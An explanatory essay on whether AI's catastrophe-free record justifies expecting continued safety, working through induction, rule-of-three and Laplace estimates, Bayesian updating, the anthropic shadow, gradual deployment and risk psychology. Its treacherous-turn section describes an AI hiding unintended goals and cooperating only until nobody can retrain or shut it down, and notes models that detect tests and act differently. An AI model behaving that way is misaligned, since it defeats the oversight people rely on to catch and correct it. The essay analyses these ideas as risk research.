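# Why people infer from AI's past harmlessness that it will stay harmless, and what psychology says about it

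## The argument that AI has done no harm so far

AI systems that write and converse came into mass use around 2023, and prominent researchers have warned since then that more advanced versions could kill huge numbers of people or permanently escape human control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind the methods these systems use, signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because no such catastrophe has happened so far, some people conclude that none will.

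A few terms help in examining that conclusion. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, as distinct from the smaller harms that AI has already caused. A clean record is a period in which a given kind of harm has not occurred. The inference from past harmlessness is the step from a clean record to the belief that the harm will not occur in future. Applied to AI, it runs as follows:

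1. People have used AI for years, while its abilities have grown.
2. In that time AI has not caused a catastrophe.
3. In whatever decides whether AI causes a catastrophe, the coming years will resemble the past ones.
4. Therefore AI will not cause a catastrophe.

Premise 3 is easy to leave unsaid, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

Public figures rarely make the argument in so bare a form. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, came fairly close in an August 2025 post, reproduced in *David Sacks is correct* (2025) on the blog Marginal Revolution. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote. Doomers are what critics call people who expect AI to end in disaster. Sacks said they had predicted that the leading model would rapidly improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become godlike. Instead, he saw the leading models clustering around similar test scores while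 companies kept overtaking one another. He added that "this could change". His argument is better than a plain appeal to the record because he compares a specific forecast with what happened. But the forecast was about one system suddenly pulling ahead, and its failure leaves open what happens if very capable systems arrive gradually, from several companies.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the doomers' track record is "literally horrible", and that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of societal collapse has no grounding in science, according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*. Hinton partly agrees, and has called such estimates a "wild guess". But Huang also told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, as Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil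 to AI*. A low figure may well be right for such a short period, but if the evidence is too thin to support 10 per cent, it is hard to see how it supports exactly zero.

The entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) bases his argument in *The death of humanity* on jobs. Forecasters said that AI would wipe out work in trucking, radiology and customer support, but unemployment in the United States stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 per cent through 2025 and most of 2026. He says the same people switched to stories about extinction in late 2023, but the fear of extinction is older than that. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with no sympathy for doomers, called the killing of humanity the "first and original" doomer risk in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in his letter *Existential Risk?* from around the same time, recalled Elon Musk, Bill Gates and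 Stephen Hawking voicing the fear about ten years earlier. Also, the fact that radiologists still have jobs is not much evidence about whether people can keep control of a system more capable than they are.

### Harm, catastrophe and false alarms

Someone who says that AI has turned out fine may mean that it has done no harm, that it has caused no catastrophe, or that people were wrong to panic about earlier technologies.

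The claim that AI has done no harm is false, and the better-informed sceptics do not make it. Ng could not see how AI might lead to extinction, but he named bias, inaccurate outputs and job displacement among its risks and cited the linguist Emily Bender's list of real harms, which includes discrimination, surveillance and data theft. Cal Newport, the sceptic who wrote *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls reckless the OpenAI experiments that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Huang wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave the "hypothetical" kind alone, which assumes there is actual harm to regulate. Hong notes that Huang's own company has released software to stop AI agents from exceeding their authority.

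As of mid-October 2026, AI has not caused a catastrophe. This is the claim that matters for the inference that AI will stay harmless, but it covers only the past. Examples of biased algorithms and stolen data do not refute it, since a technology can do a great deal of small damage without ever threatening civilisation.

Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, by which he means a contagious and irrational fear that it will destroy society. Ng found this a sound argument. Even if the history is right, it concerns other technologies and the people who feared them, and it applies to AI only if people arrived at today's warnings in a similar way. Andreessen himself allows that many new technologies "have led to bad outcomes", and that a panic can form around a legitimate concern.

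### Induction and Russell's chicken

Philosophers call the step from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. For example, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves have. David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies this step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his answer as a dilemma. The step seems to need a principle that nature will carry on as it has. Pure logic cannot establish this principle, because the idea that nature might change contains no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because anyone who argues from nature's past uniformity to its future uniformity already assumes the principle. Hume concluded that people take this step out of habit rather than reason.

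Hume's argument, if accepted in full, casts doubt on every prediction equally. People who fear AI also reason from past cases, so the argument favors neither side. For AI, it is more useful to ask which past patterns we have good reason to extend.

In his chapter *On Induction*, Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. As far as the chicken could tell, each meal was another reason to expect the next, so its confidence would have been highest on the morning it died. Russell used the story to make the point that repetition causes animals and people to expect more of the same whether or not they have good grounds to, and the expectation feels much the same to them in either case.

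Russell did accept repetition as evidence. Under his principle of induction, the more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more likely they are to occur together next time, though this never becomes certain. He also held that a probability is always relative to some body of data. A man who has seen a great many white swans may argue soundly that all swans are white, and the existence of black swans does not show that he reasoned badly. If he also knows that colour varies a good deal within many species, he should be less confident. By this standard, the chicken may have reasoned well enough from what it knew, which did not include why farmers keep chickens.

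The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on all of her birthdays so far. This gives her no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one, because everyone knows that people are a year older on each birthday. Some philosophers, including John Norton, conclude that no general rule justifies induction and that each sound inference depends on a particular fact about its subject. For AI, premise 3 would have to be that fact, and someone would have to argue for it.

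Long stretches of time can look like evidence when they are not. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that the "intelligence explosion" has gone sixty years without empirical validation. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine better than human engineers at designing machines would build a better one still, leading to runaway improvement. His claim applies only once such a machine exists, and for most of those sixty years nobody had anything close to one, so most of that period could not have tested it.

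### Base rates and hazard rates

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome within a class of comparable cases. If 2 in 100 bridges of a certain design have failed, 2 per cent is the natural starting estimate for the next. With AI, it is unclear which cases are comparable. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the final effects of fire or the printing press, that going ahead with them was on balance good, and that people should go ahead with AI too. He described existential risk from AI as one "distant possibility" among many. Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. He then tried to rescue Cowen's argument with a base rate. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none has killed humanity, which gives a rate of about 0 per cent. But he also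 considered the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one among human ancestors. By his rough account, the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a rate of about 100 per cent. Alexander offered neither figure as a serious estimate. The estimate depends largely on the class chosen, so anyone who uses a base rate for AI has to defend that choice on other grounds.

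A hazard rate follows a single thing through time. It is the chance that a harm occurs in a given period, provided it has not occurred before. If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of a clean record over n years is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.6 per cent every year in one world, while in another it starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles annually. The chance of five years without harm is about 97 per cent in both, so a person could not tell from five such years which world she was in. By year ten, the hazard rate is still 0.6 per cent in the first world but more than 50 per cent in the second. The chicken's situation was like the second world, because its risk rose as it fattened and its daily meals gave no sign of this.

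Hazard rates can also fall. Huang compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced, and the comparison is fair for many kinds of harm. Crashes are frequent, each kills a few people at most, and engineers can study the wreck and change the next model. People can measure the rate of such small harms and reduce it. With a catastrophe, there may be no earlier events to count, and possibly nobody able to use the lesson afterwards.

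### Which precedents get onto the list

The appeal to earlier technologies has a weakness of its own. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers to reject the fear of extinction, made this appeal in the 2023 Munk Debate. He said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, that people believed passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour, and that critics of computers had said fifty years earlier what critics of AI were saying now. Fortune (2026) reports that he was still comparing AI to past technological revolutions in May 2026, though by then he was talking about jobs.

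LeCun's and Andreessen's lists include only technologies that people now regard as safe, or at least as well worth having. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the cases that passed some filter as if they were all the cases. The lists leave out passenger airships, pesticides that poisoned land and people, and food additives that turned out to cause cancer. These were new technologies too, and the people who distrusted them were right. Both Andreessen and LeCun cite the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old scares about new inventions. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive.

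Suppose people have raised 100 serious alarms about new technologies, of which 60 were false and 40 were sound. Someone who collects foolish predictions will display only the 60 false ones. People who see the collection will conclude that alarms are always false, when the true share is 60 per cent. The collection would look the same whether there had been 4 sound alarms or 400.

One decent reply from defenders of the precedents is that a complete list might still favour them. The objection shows that the existing lists cannot settle how often alarms are right, but most alarms could still be wrong. Will Petillo attempted a fuller tally in *Memetic Judo #1*, limited to disasters that many relevant experts had predicted. He judged fears of overpopulation false and those about the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war broadly sound, and he thought preventive efforts explained why the worst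 had not happened. His list has only four entries and was drawn up from memory, so it is very weak evidence.

The other reply is that, for extinction in particular, nobody has left harmful technologies off the list. Airships and pesticides belong on it, and they did not wipe out humanity either. The count of zero is therefore accurate, but humans could never observe any other count, because no one would be left to record an extinction.

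Andreessen bases his case against extinction mainly on the nature of AI rather than on history. He argues that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it cannot decide to kill anyone. Survivorship bias is not an objection to that argument, because its soundness depends on what AI systems are like.

### When the record is good evidence

People trust clean records all the time and are often right to. A passenger who boards an airliner because that model has made millions of flights without a crash is reasoning well. There have been many flights, the next one will closely resemble them, a dangerous fault would probably have shown itself by now, and no crashes have been left out of the record. The same confidence in AI is reasonable where these conditions hold. If millions of people use a system for the same task month after month without disaster, that is real evidence that the system will not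 cause one next month when used for that task.

The inference becomes an error when someone carries that confidence over to a case unlike any in the record, such as a system with much greater abilities, or one with access to money, laboratories or weapons that its predecessors lacked. How serious the error is depends on what people warned about. Anyone who predicted that the chatbots of 2023 would end civilisation within a year was wrong and should lose credibility. But people who warned about far more capable machines expected the same quiet years as people who were not worried, so those years are not evidence for either view. The weakness of this argument for safety is not evidence of danger, either. Someone who gives up the inference still has to find out, from the systems themselves and from the people who build them, whether the hazard rate is rising.

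## What a record without catastrophe can and cannot show

If nothing about AI changes and its hazard rate is the same every year, premise 3 is true, which favors the inference from past harmlessness. Even then, a few years without a catastrophe rule out less than one might expect.

### The rule of three

Doctors meet the same problem whenever a new treatment has not yet harmed anyone. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand offered them a shortcut in an article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons. Let p be the chance that a single operation does serious harm, and assume that the operations are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of the next. The chance of n operations in a row without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ.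 The higher the risk, the less likely such a run becomes. To find the largest risk that still fits the record, statisticians by convention look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its risk is about 3/n. After 300 operations in which nothing went wrong, the bound is about 1 per cent. The approximation is good when n is above 30 and passable at 20, where it gives 15 per cent and the exact answer is 14.

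Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to well-known reports of keyhole surgery on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the reports mentioned an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or to death. Depending on the report, the upper bound on the risk of such an injury per operation still ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The true risk may be far lower. But one report had already declared keyhole surgery the "method of choice" for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature, or even irresponsible, when based on a single study.

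Applying the rule to AI requires deciding what counts as a trial. People have used conversational AI on a mass scale for nearly four years. If each year is a trial, n is 4, which is too small for the shortcut, but solving the original equation gives an upper bound of 53 per cent a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk has been that high, though four years without catastrophe cannot exclude it by the usual standard. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent a year would take about 300 such years.

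If each conversation is a trial instead, n is in the billions and the bound becomes tiny. But conversations are not independent tests of what people fear, because every copy of a model has the same faults. If a model would give working instructions for a biological weapon only to someone who asked in a particular way, a billion conversations about recipes and homework would not reveal it.

### Laplace's rule of succession

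The rule of three gives a ceiling, and people who have to make a decision often want a single estimate. A famous recipe for one comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He supposed that, before any evidence comes in, the unknown chance of an event is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. After n trials in which the event has not happened, the chance that it happens on the next trial is then

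∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Taking history to be five thousand years long, he made it a bet of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added immediately that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes it rise.

For AI, Laplace's rule turns four clean years into a 1/6, or about 17 per cent, chance of catastrophe in the fifth. This should worry anyone who finds the record reassuring on its own, but it is a poor forecast because the rule starts at 50 per cent before the first trial. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that anyone who applied the rule at the start of 1950, soon after the Soviet Union had joined the United States as a nuclear power, would have put the risk of nuclear war that year at 50 per cent. The rule would also have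 given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, an even chance of collapsing in its first year. The essay suggests using 1/(n + M + 2) instead, where n is the number of clean years and M is chosen to make the starting figure sensible. If someone starts at 1 per cent, M is 98, and four clean years lower the estimate only to 1/104, or 0.96 per cent, so the result depends almost entirely on the starting figure.

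The choice of time unit also affects the result. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula gives the same answer however the time is divided. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). After four years without a catastrophe, it gives a 20 per cent chance of one in the next year, which is no more believable than Laplace's figure. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

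Statisticians call a person's belief before seeing the data a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much it matters when the count of harms is zero. Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8 per cent, twelve times that of the old agent. But if the new agent were as risky as the old one, all 167 patients would still escape a reaction about 78 per cent of the time, so the clean record hardly shows whether the two agents differ in risk.

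Winkler and colleagues instead start from the old agent's known rate and assume a 95 per cent chance that the new one is less than five times as risky. After the 167 patients, their upper bound is 0.11 per cent. When they try several priors that statisticians regard as neutral, the bound ranges from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. AI has no equivalent starting point, because no comparable technology has a known rate of catastrophe, and Scott Alexander's two base rates showed how much the starting figure depends on the comparison chosen.

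Treating a clean record as proof of zero risk can also lead to absurd conclusions. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If that record had proved that the test never gave false positives, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. Estimating the false-positive rate with the rule of three gives a 1.8 per cent chance that she had it. Using the prior that Winkler and colleagues formed after consulting medical experts gives 5.3 per cent.

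### How far four clean years should move a belief

Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change with evidence, and it makes the value of a clean record easy to calculate. Suppose Anna thinks it equally likely that AI carries a constant yearly hazard h of causing a catastrophe and that it carries none. If there is no hazard, a clean record is certain. If there is one, the chance of n clean years is (1 − h)ⁿ. After n such years, her belief in the hazard should be

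(1 − h)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − h)ⁿ + 1].

Someone might think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and that otherwise it poses no risk of catastrophe. If dangerous AI would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, it would still have a 41 per cent chance of going four years without one, and after four such years her belief that AI is dangerous falls to about 29 per cent. If the yearly risk would be 2 per cent, that chance is 92 per cent, and her belief falls only to about 48 per cent.

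| Clean years | Belief in a 20% yearly hazard | Belief in a 2% yearly hazard | Belief in a danger that begins above a capability not yet reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 29% | 48% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 27% | 50% |

Given the record so far, anyone who was confident in 2023 that AI had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year should now be much less confident. But a 2 per cent annual risk is still terrible, since it adds up to a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe within thirty years. It would take 109 years without a catastrophe to bring Anna's confidence in the 2 per cent estimate below 10 per cent.

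The last column stays at 50 per cent because, until a system reaches the dangerous level, a clean record is certain whether or not the danger is real. In practice people are unsure where that level lies. Suppose Anna thinks that, if the danger is real, there is a one in four chance that AI passed the level four years ago and has carried a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe each year since. The clean record then lowers her belief in the danger from 50 to 46 per cent. She mostly gives up the idea that AI has already passed the level, and should be nearly as worried as before about systems that have yet to reach it.

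Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens can be a slow way to learn about the risk, and sometimes we learn nothing from it. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements of its path settled the matter. Nobody would have taken comfort from the fact that it had not hit yet. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of AI catastrophe, put catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI system acting against its makers' intentions, in the same category. They think the true risk may be zero, and that observation and research can help to find out.

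### New models, more autonomy and wider access

So far we have treated the hazard rate as constant, except in the case of the hidden threshold. In reality, the system being tested keeps changing. Laplace wrote that players who switch to a different coin for every throw can learn nothing about the next throw from earlier results, and would be foolish to rely on them.

Companies keep replacing their AI models with considerably more capable ones, but a new model usually has a lot in common with the last, including the basic method behind it and much of the training data, so the old record should still count for something. A crude way to allow for the change is to halve the weight of each year's experience every year. The four clean years then count as a little under two. However long the record gets, it can never be worth more than two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, so Anna's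 belief in a 20 per cent hazard would never fall below 39 per cent. Halving is an arbitrary choice, and a slower discount would leave the record worth more, but old experience would still count for less and less if the technology kept changing.

Greater autonomy can raise the risk even if a model makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose two systems each get 1 in 1,000 bank transfers wrong. The first drafts each transfer for a clerk to approve, and the clerk catches most of the errors. The second sends the money itself. Years of good results from the first system are partly due to the clerk, so they are weak evidence of what would happen without the clerk.

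The number of users also affects what a clean record can show. If one person in ten million would attempt mass murder with an AI system capable of helping, a million users would have about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, and a billion users would include about a hundred. A clean record among a small, selected group of early users would not show that the same model is safe for everyone.

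### The treacherous turn

Changes like these make an old record less relevant. More troublingly, a good record could be misleading from the start if a system behaves well because it is weak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a scenario, which he called the treacherous turn. Training leaves a system with a goal that its developers did not intend, and the system can predict that they would retrain it or switch it off if they noticed the goal. As long as they can do so, cooperating with them is the best way for it to pursue the goal. Once nobody can stop it, it loses that reason to cooperate and its behaviour changes. As with Russell's chicken, the observers would have the longest run of good experience just before the change.

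By Bayes' rule, a clean record is evidence that an AI system is safe only if a deceptive system would be less likely to produce it. If both would pass every test, passing is no evidence either way. But if a deceptive system occasionally gives itself away, a long clean record can be strong evidence of safety. Suppose that a safe system always passes and a deceptive one fails 5 per cent of tests, independently each time. The deceptive system would have less than an 8 per cent chance of passing fifty in a row, so after fifty passes, someone who had put the chance of deception at 50 per cent should lower it to about 7 per cent.

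The value of testing therefore depends on how often, if ever, a deceptive system would slip up during tests. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 found that leading AI models can often recognize tests and sometimes behave differently when they do. This weakens the evidence from passed tests, but it does not show that any current system is waiting for a chance to take over.

Sceptics fairly object that if bad behaviour confirms the fear of a treacherous turn, and good behaviour is what a clever deceiver would show, no record could count against it. People who take the fear seriously therefore need other evidence that could count against their view. For example, researchers could look for signs of deception in a model's internal workings, or build tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary use. Those who expect a treacherous turn also need independent reasons to think that training produces goals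 a model would hide, since a harmless model would also produce a clean record, and so the record doesn't support their theory.

### The anthropic shadow

A record can also mislead because only survivors can read it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy all observers occur. It concerns natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose risks scientists estimate from past frequencies. Nobody can find an event in their own planet's past that would have prevented them from existing. This selection effect is called "anthropic" because the observers' own existence causes it.

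Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and every hundred million years each living planet has a 10 per cent chance of an impact that permanently kills everything on it. After a billion years, about 349 planets still have life. If astronomers arise on all 349 and study their own planet's history, none of them will find such an impact. They might all conclude that the rate is zero, even though it was 10 per cent throughout.

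Some philosophers accept that no survivor could find such an event but think survivors should still treat their survival as evidence. In a well-known example, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds himself alive after they have fired. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has an excellent reason to think that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, an astronomer who began with equal belief in an impact rate of 10 per cent and a rate of zero should take her planet's survival as evidence for zero. Her planet had a 35 per cent chance of surviving if the rate was 10 per cent and was certain to survive if it was zero, so her belief in the 10 per cent rate should drop from 50 to about 26 per cent. On this view, the mistake is to treat a clean record as proof of a zero rate, which an ordinary Bayesian calculation already avoids.

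A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that this argument treats the observer's planet as one picked out in advance. If she can say only that some planet has observers, she has learned nothing, because with 1,000 planets that was practically certain on either view. The correct description of the evidence depends on how one should reason as one of many possible observers, which philosophers have not agreed on.

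The dispute has limited importance for AI, because the anthropic shadow applies only to events that leave nobody to notice them. A catastrophe that killed a hundred million people, or one in which humans survived but permanently lost control, would leave many witnesses, so the absence of such events since 2023 is a real observation. The anthropic shadow is a good reason to put little weight on the fact that no technology has ever caused human extinction, but it is not a reason to ignore the past few years.

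### The case for gradual deployment

The best argument for trusting the record is that, although conditions change, they change slowly enough for people to learn along the way. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. In their paraphrase, Yann LeCun holds that catastrophic risks can be managed through gradual, iterative development and countermeasures. He expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, as they did with earlier technologies. For instance, a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

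Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove reliable in less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI and by examining a system from the inside.

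If this is right, much of the inference from past harmlessness still holds. Experience with today's systems may provide little evidence about AI in twenty years, but it provides a fair amount about slightly more capable systems, and experience with those will inform the step after that. The argument works only if each step is small, faults appear while a system still has little power, and people can survive the first serious failure and are willing to fix its cause before moving on.

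There is good evidence that AI has been introduced in small steps in some areas. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly companies could move from one stage of testing to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now two years old, and they measure how much people use AI, not how capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but they claim that businesses and institutions will still take a long time to use the improvements. If a danger needs only one careless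 or malicious user, it could arise before most people have adopted the technology.

The record on whether faults show up early is mixed. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would often mean that the doctor had already spotted the problem. Real use revealed the fault that testing had missed, as the defence would lead us to expect, but patients were exposed to it in the meantime. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot had evidently not expected people to have long conversations with it. When people did, its bizarre behaviour was immediately obvious, and the chatbot could do little damage.

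Social media is a harder case, and Narayanan and Kapoor raise it themselves. Recommendation algorithms spread over years in public view, and critics blame them for many social ills. Yet researchers still disagree about how much harm they have done, and regulators have been slow to act. People can usually work out what failed after a car crash, but when the harm is diffuse or has many possible causes, a technology can arrive gradually without anyone learning much from it. A deceptive system would be worse still, because its faults would be least visible in the trials meant to reveal them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. It is encouraging that people caught it, but the cases people catch are bound to be the less skilful ones.

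The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues, in a paraphrase by Koçak and colleagues, that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but would get no second chance after an existential failure. Koçak and colleagues compared his reasoning with LeCun's and found that the two agree about what present technology can do and that both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. Four years without a catastrophe do not settle either question. Smaller accidents would be more informative, since each one shows whether people noticed the failure in time and could contain it.

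The hacking of Hugging Face in 2026 was an accident of this kind. It caused no catastrophe, and people found out about it and could respond, which is how gradual learning should work. But it happened during OpenAI's experiments, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly from deployment. They rely on customers and regulators to withhold power from a system until it has earned their trust. That does not help much if a system can do damage outside the company while its developers are still experimenting with it.

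Finally, companies have to be willing to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the cautious self-driving car company Waymo has done better than its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence, and they believe safety was a large part of the reason. They also list industries in which competition did reduce safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and they say that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of their accidents. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry may make it hardest to stop and fix a fault. So gradual deployment can make a clean record meaningful, but only where somebody has the power to halt the next step and is prepared to use it. If such caution is what has kept the record clean, citing the record as a reason to abandon the caution would be a mistake that psychologists call the preparedness paradox.

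## How people judge rare disasters they have not experienced

Most people judge how far a clean record should reassure them by a feeling of how dangerous something is, rather than by Bayes' rule. That feeling depends partly on how they learned about the danger. People who learn from their own trials tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are, while people who read the odds tend to act as if rare events were more likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

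Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look up the side effects learn that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. A doctor knows these figures too, but also remembers many vaccinated children, hardly any of whom had either reaction. The doctor and the parents may therefore disagree about the vaccine even though they accept the same figures.

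### Sampling from two buttons

In 2004 Hertwig and colleagues tested the idea on 100 students in Haifa. Half read a full description of two options, such as a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen. Each click was free and showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's option. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money. Each student faced three of six such choices, so 25 students in each group made each choice.

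| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Certain loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
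| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |

The choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a risk of losing 32 is the closest to a decision about a disaster. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* likewise describes protective decisions as choices between a certain loss, such as an insurance premium, and a chance of a much larger one. About a third of the students who read the odds took the risk, compared with nearly three quarters of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if sampling made the rare outcome count for less. The difference on the last problem in the table was small enough to be due to chance.

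*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of about 10 points, much smaller than the one in Haifa. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and it widened as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on the same measure. Outside the laboratory, many precautions only reduce a danger, so people are choosing between a larger risk and a smaller one. The gap may be weaker in those cases than the best-known experiments suggest.

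### Missing the rare event altogether

The largest cause of the gap is that people stop sampling too early. The students in Haifa made a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. In the pooled data, the median was 20 draws across both options, and in 36 per cent of cases at least one possible outcome never came up.

Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening on each draw. The chance that it is absent from 20 draws is

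0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent.

If a person divides her 20 draws equally between two buttons, she tries the dangerous one only ten times, and her chance of missing the event rises to 90 per cent.

If 1,000 people each make 20 draws from the dangerous button, about 818 will never see the event, 165 will see it once and 17 will see it more than once. If they all take their samples at face value, the 818 will put the risk at zero and everyone else will put it at 5 per cent or higher. Their estimates will average about 1 per cent, which is correct, but most people will feel too safe and a minority will be far too worried. A person needs about 300 draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the event at least once, which is the rule of three in reverse.

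People do search for longer when they have a reason to. Wulff and colleagues list an experiment in which tenfold rewards raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33, but someone who draws 33 times still has a 72 per cent chance of missing an event that occurs in 1 per cent of draws. They also list two experiments in which fearful people drew more than happy ones (45 draws against 28 in one, and 45 against 6 in the other). If the same holds elsewhere, people who already feel safe will tend to stop looking sooner, and so be less likely to discover it if they are wrong.

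### When people have seen the event

A person who has never drawn the rare loss has a misleading sample, but may be reasoning well from it. Fox and Hadar argue that this sampling error explains the whole gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, disagree, arguing that people give rare events too little weight even once sampling error is accounted for.

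The Haifa results give the objection some support. Of the 25 students who sampled the 32-point loss, 12 saw it less often than its true rate, and all 12 gambled. The other 13 saw it at least as often as its true rate, and 6 of them gambled. That is 46 per cent, fairly close to the 36 per cent among students who had read the odds, although 13 people are too few to prove much.

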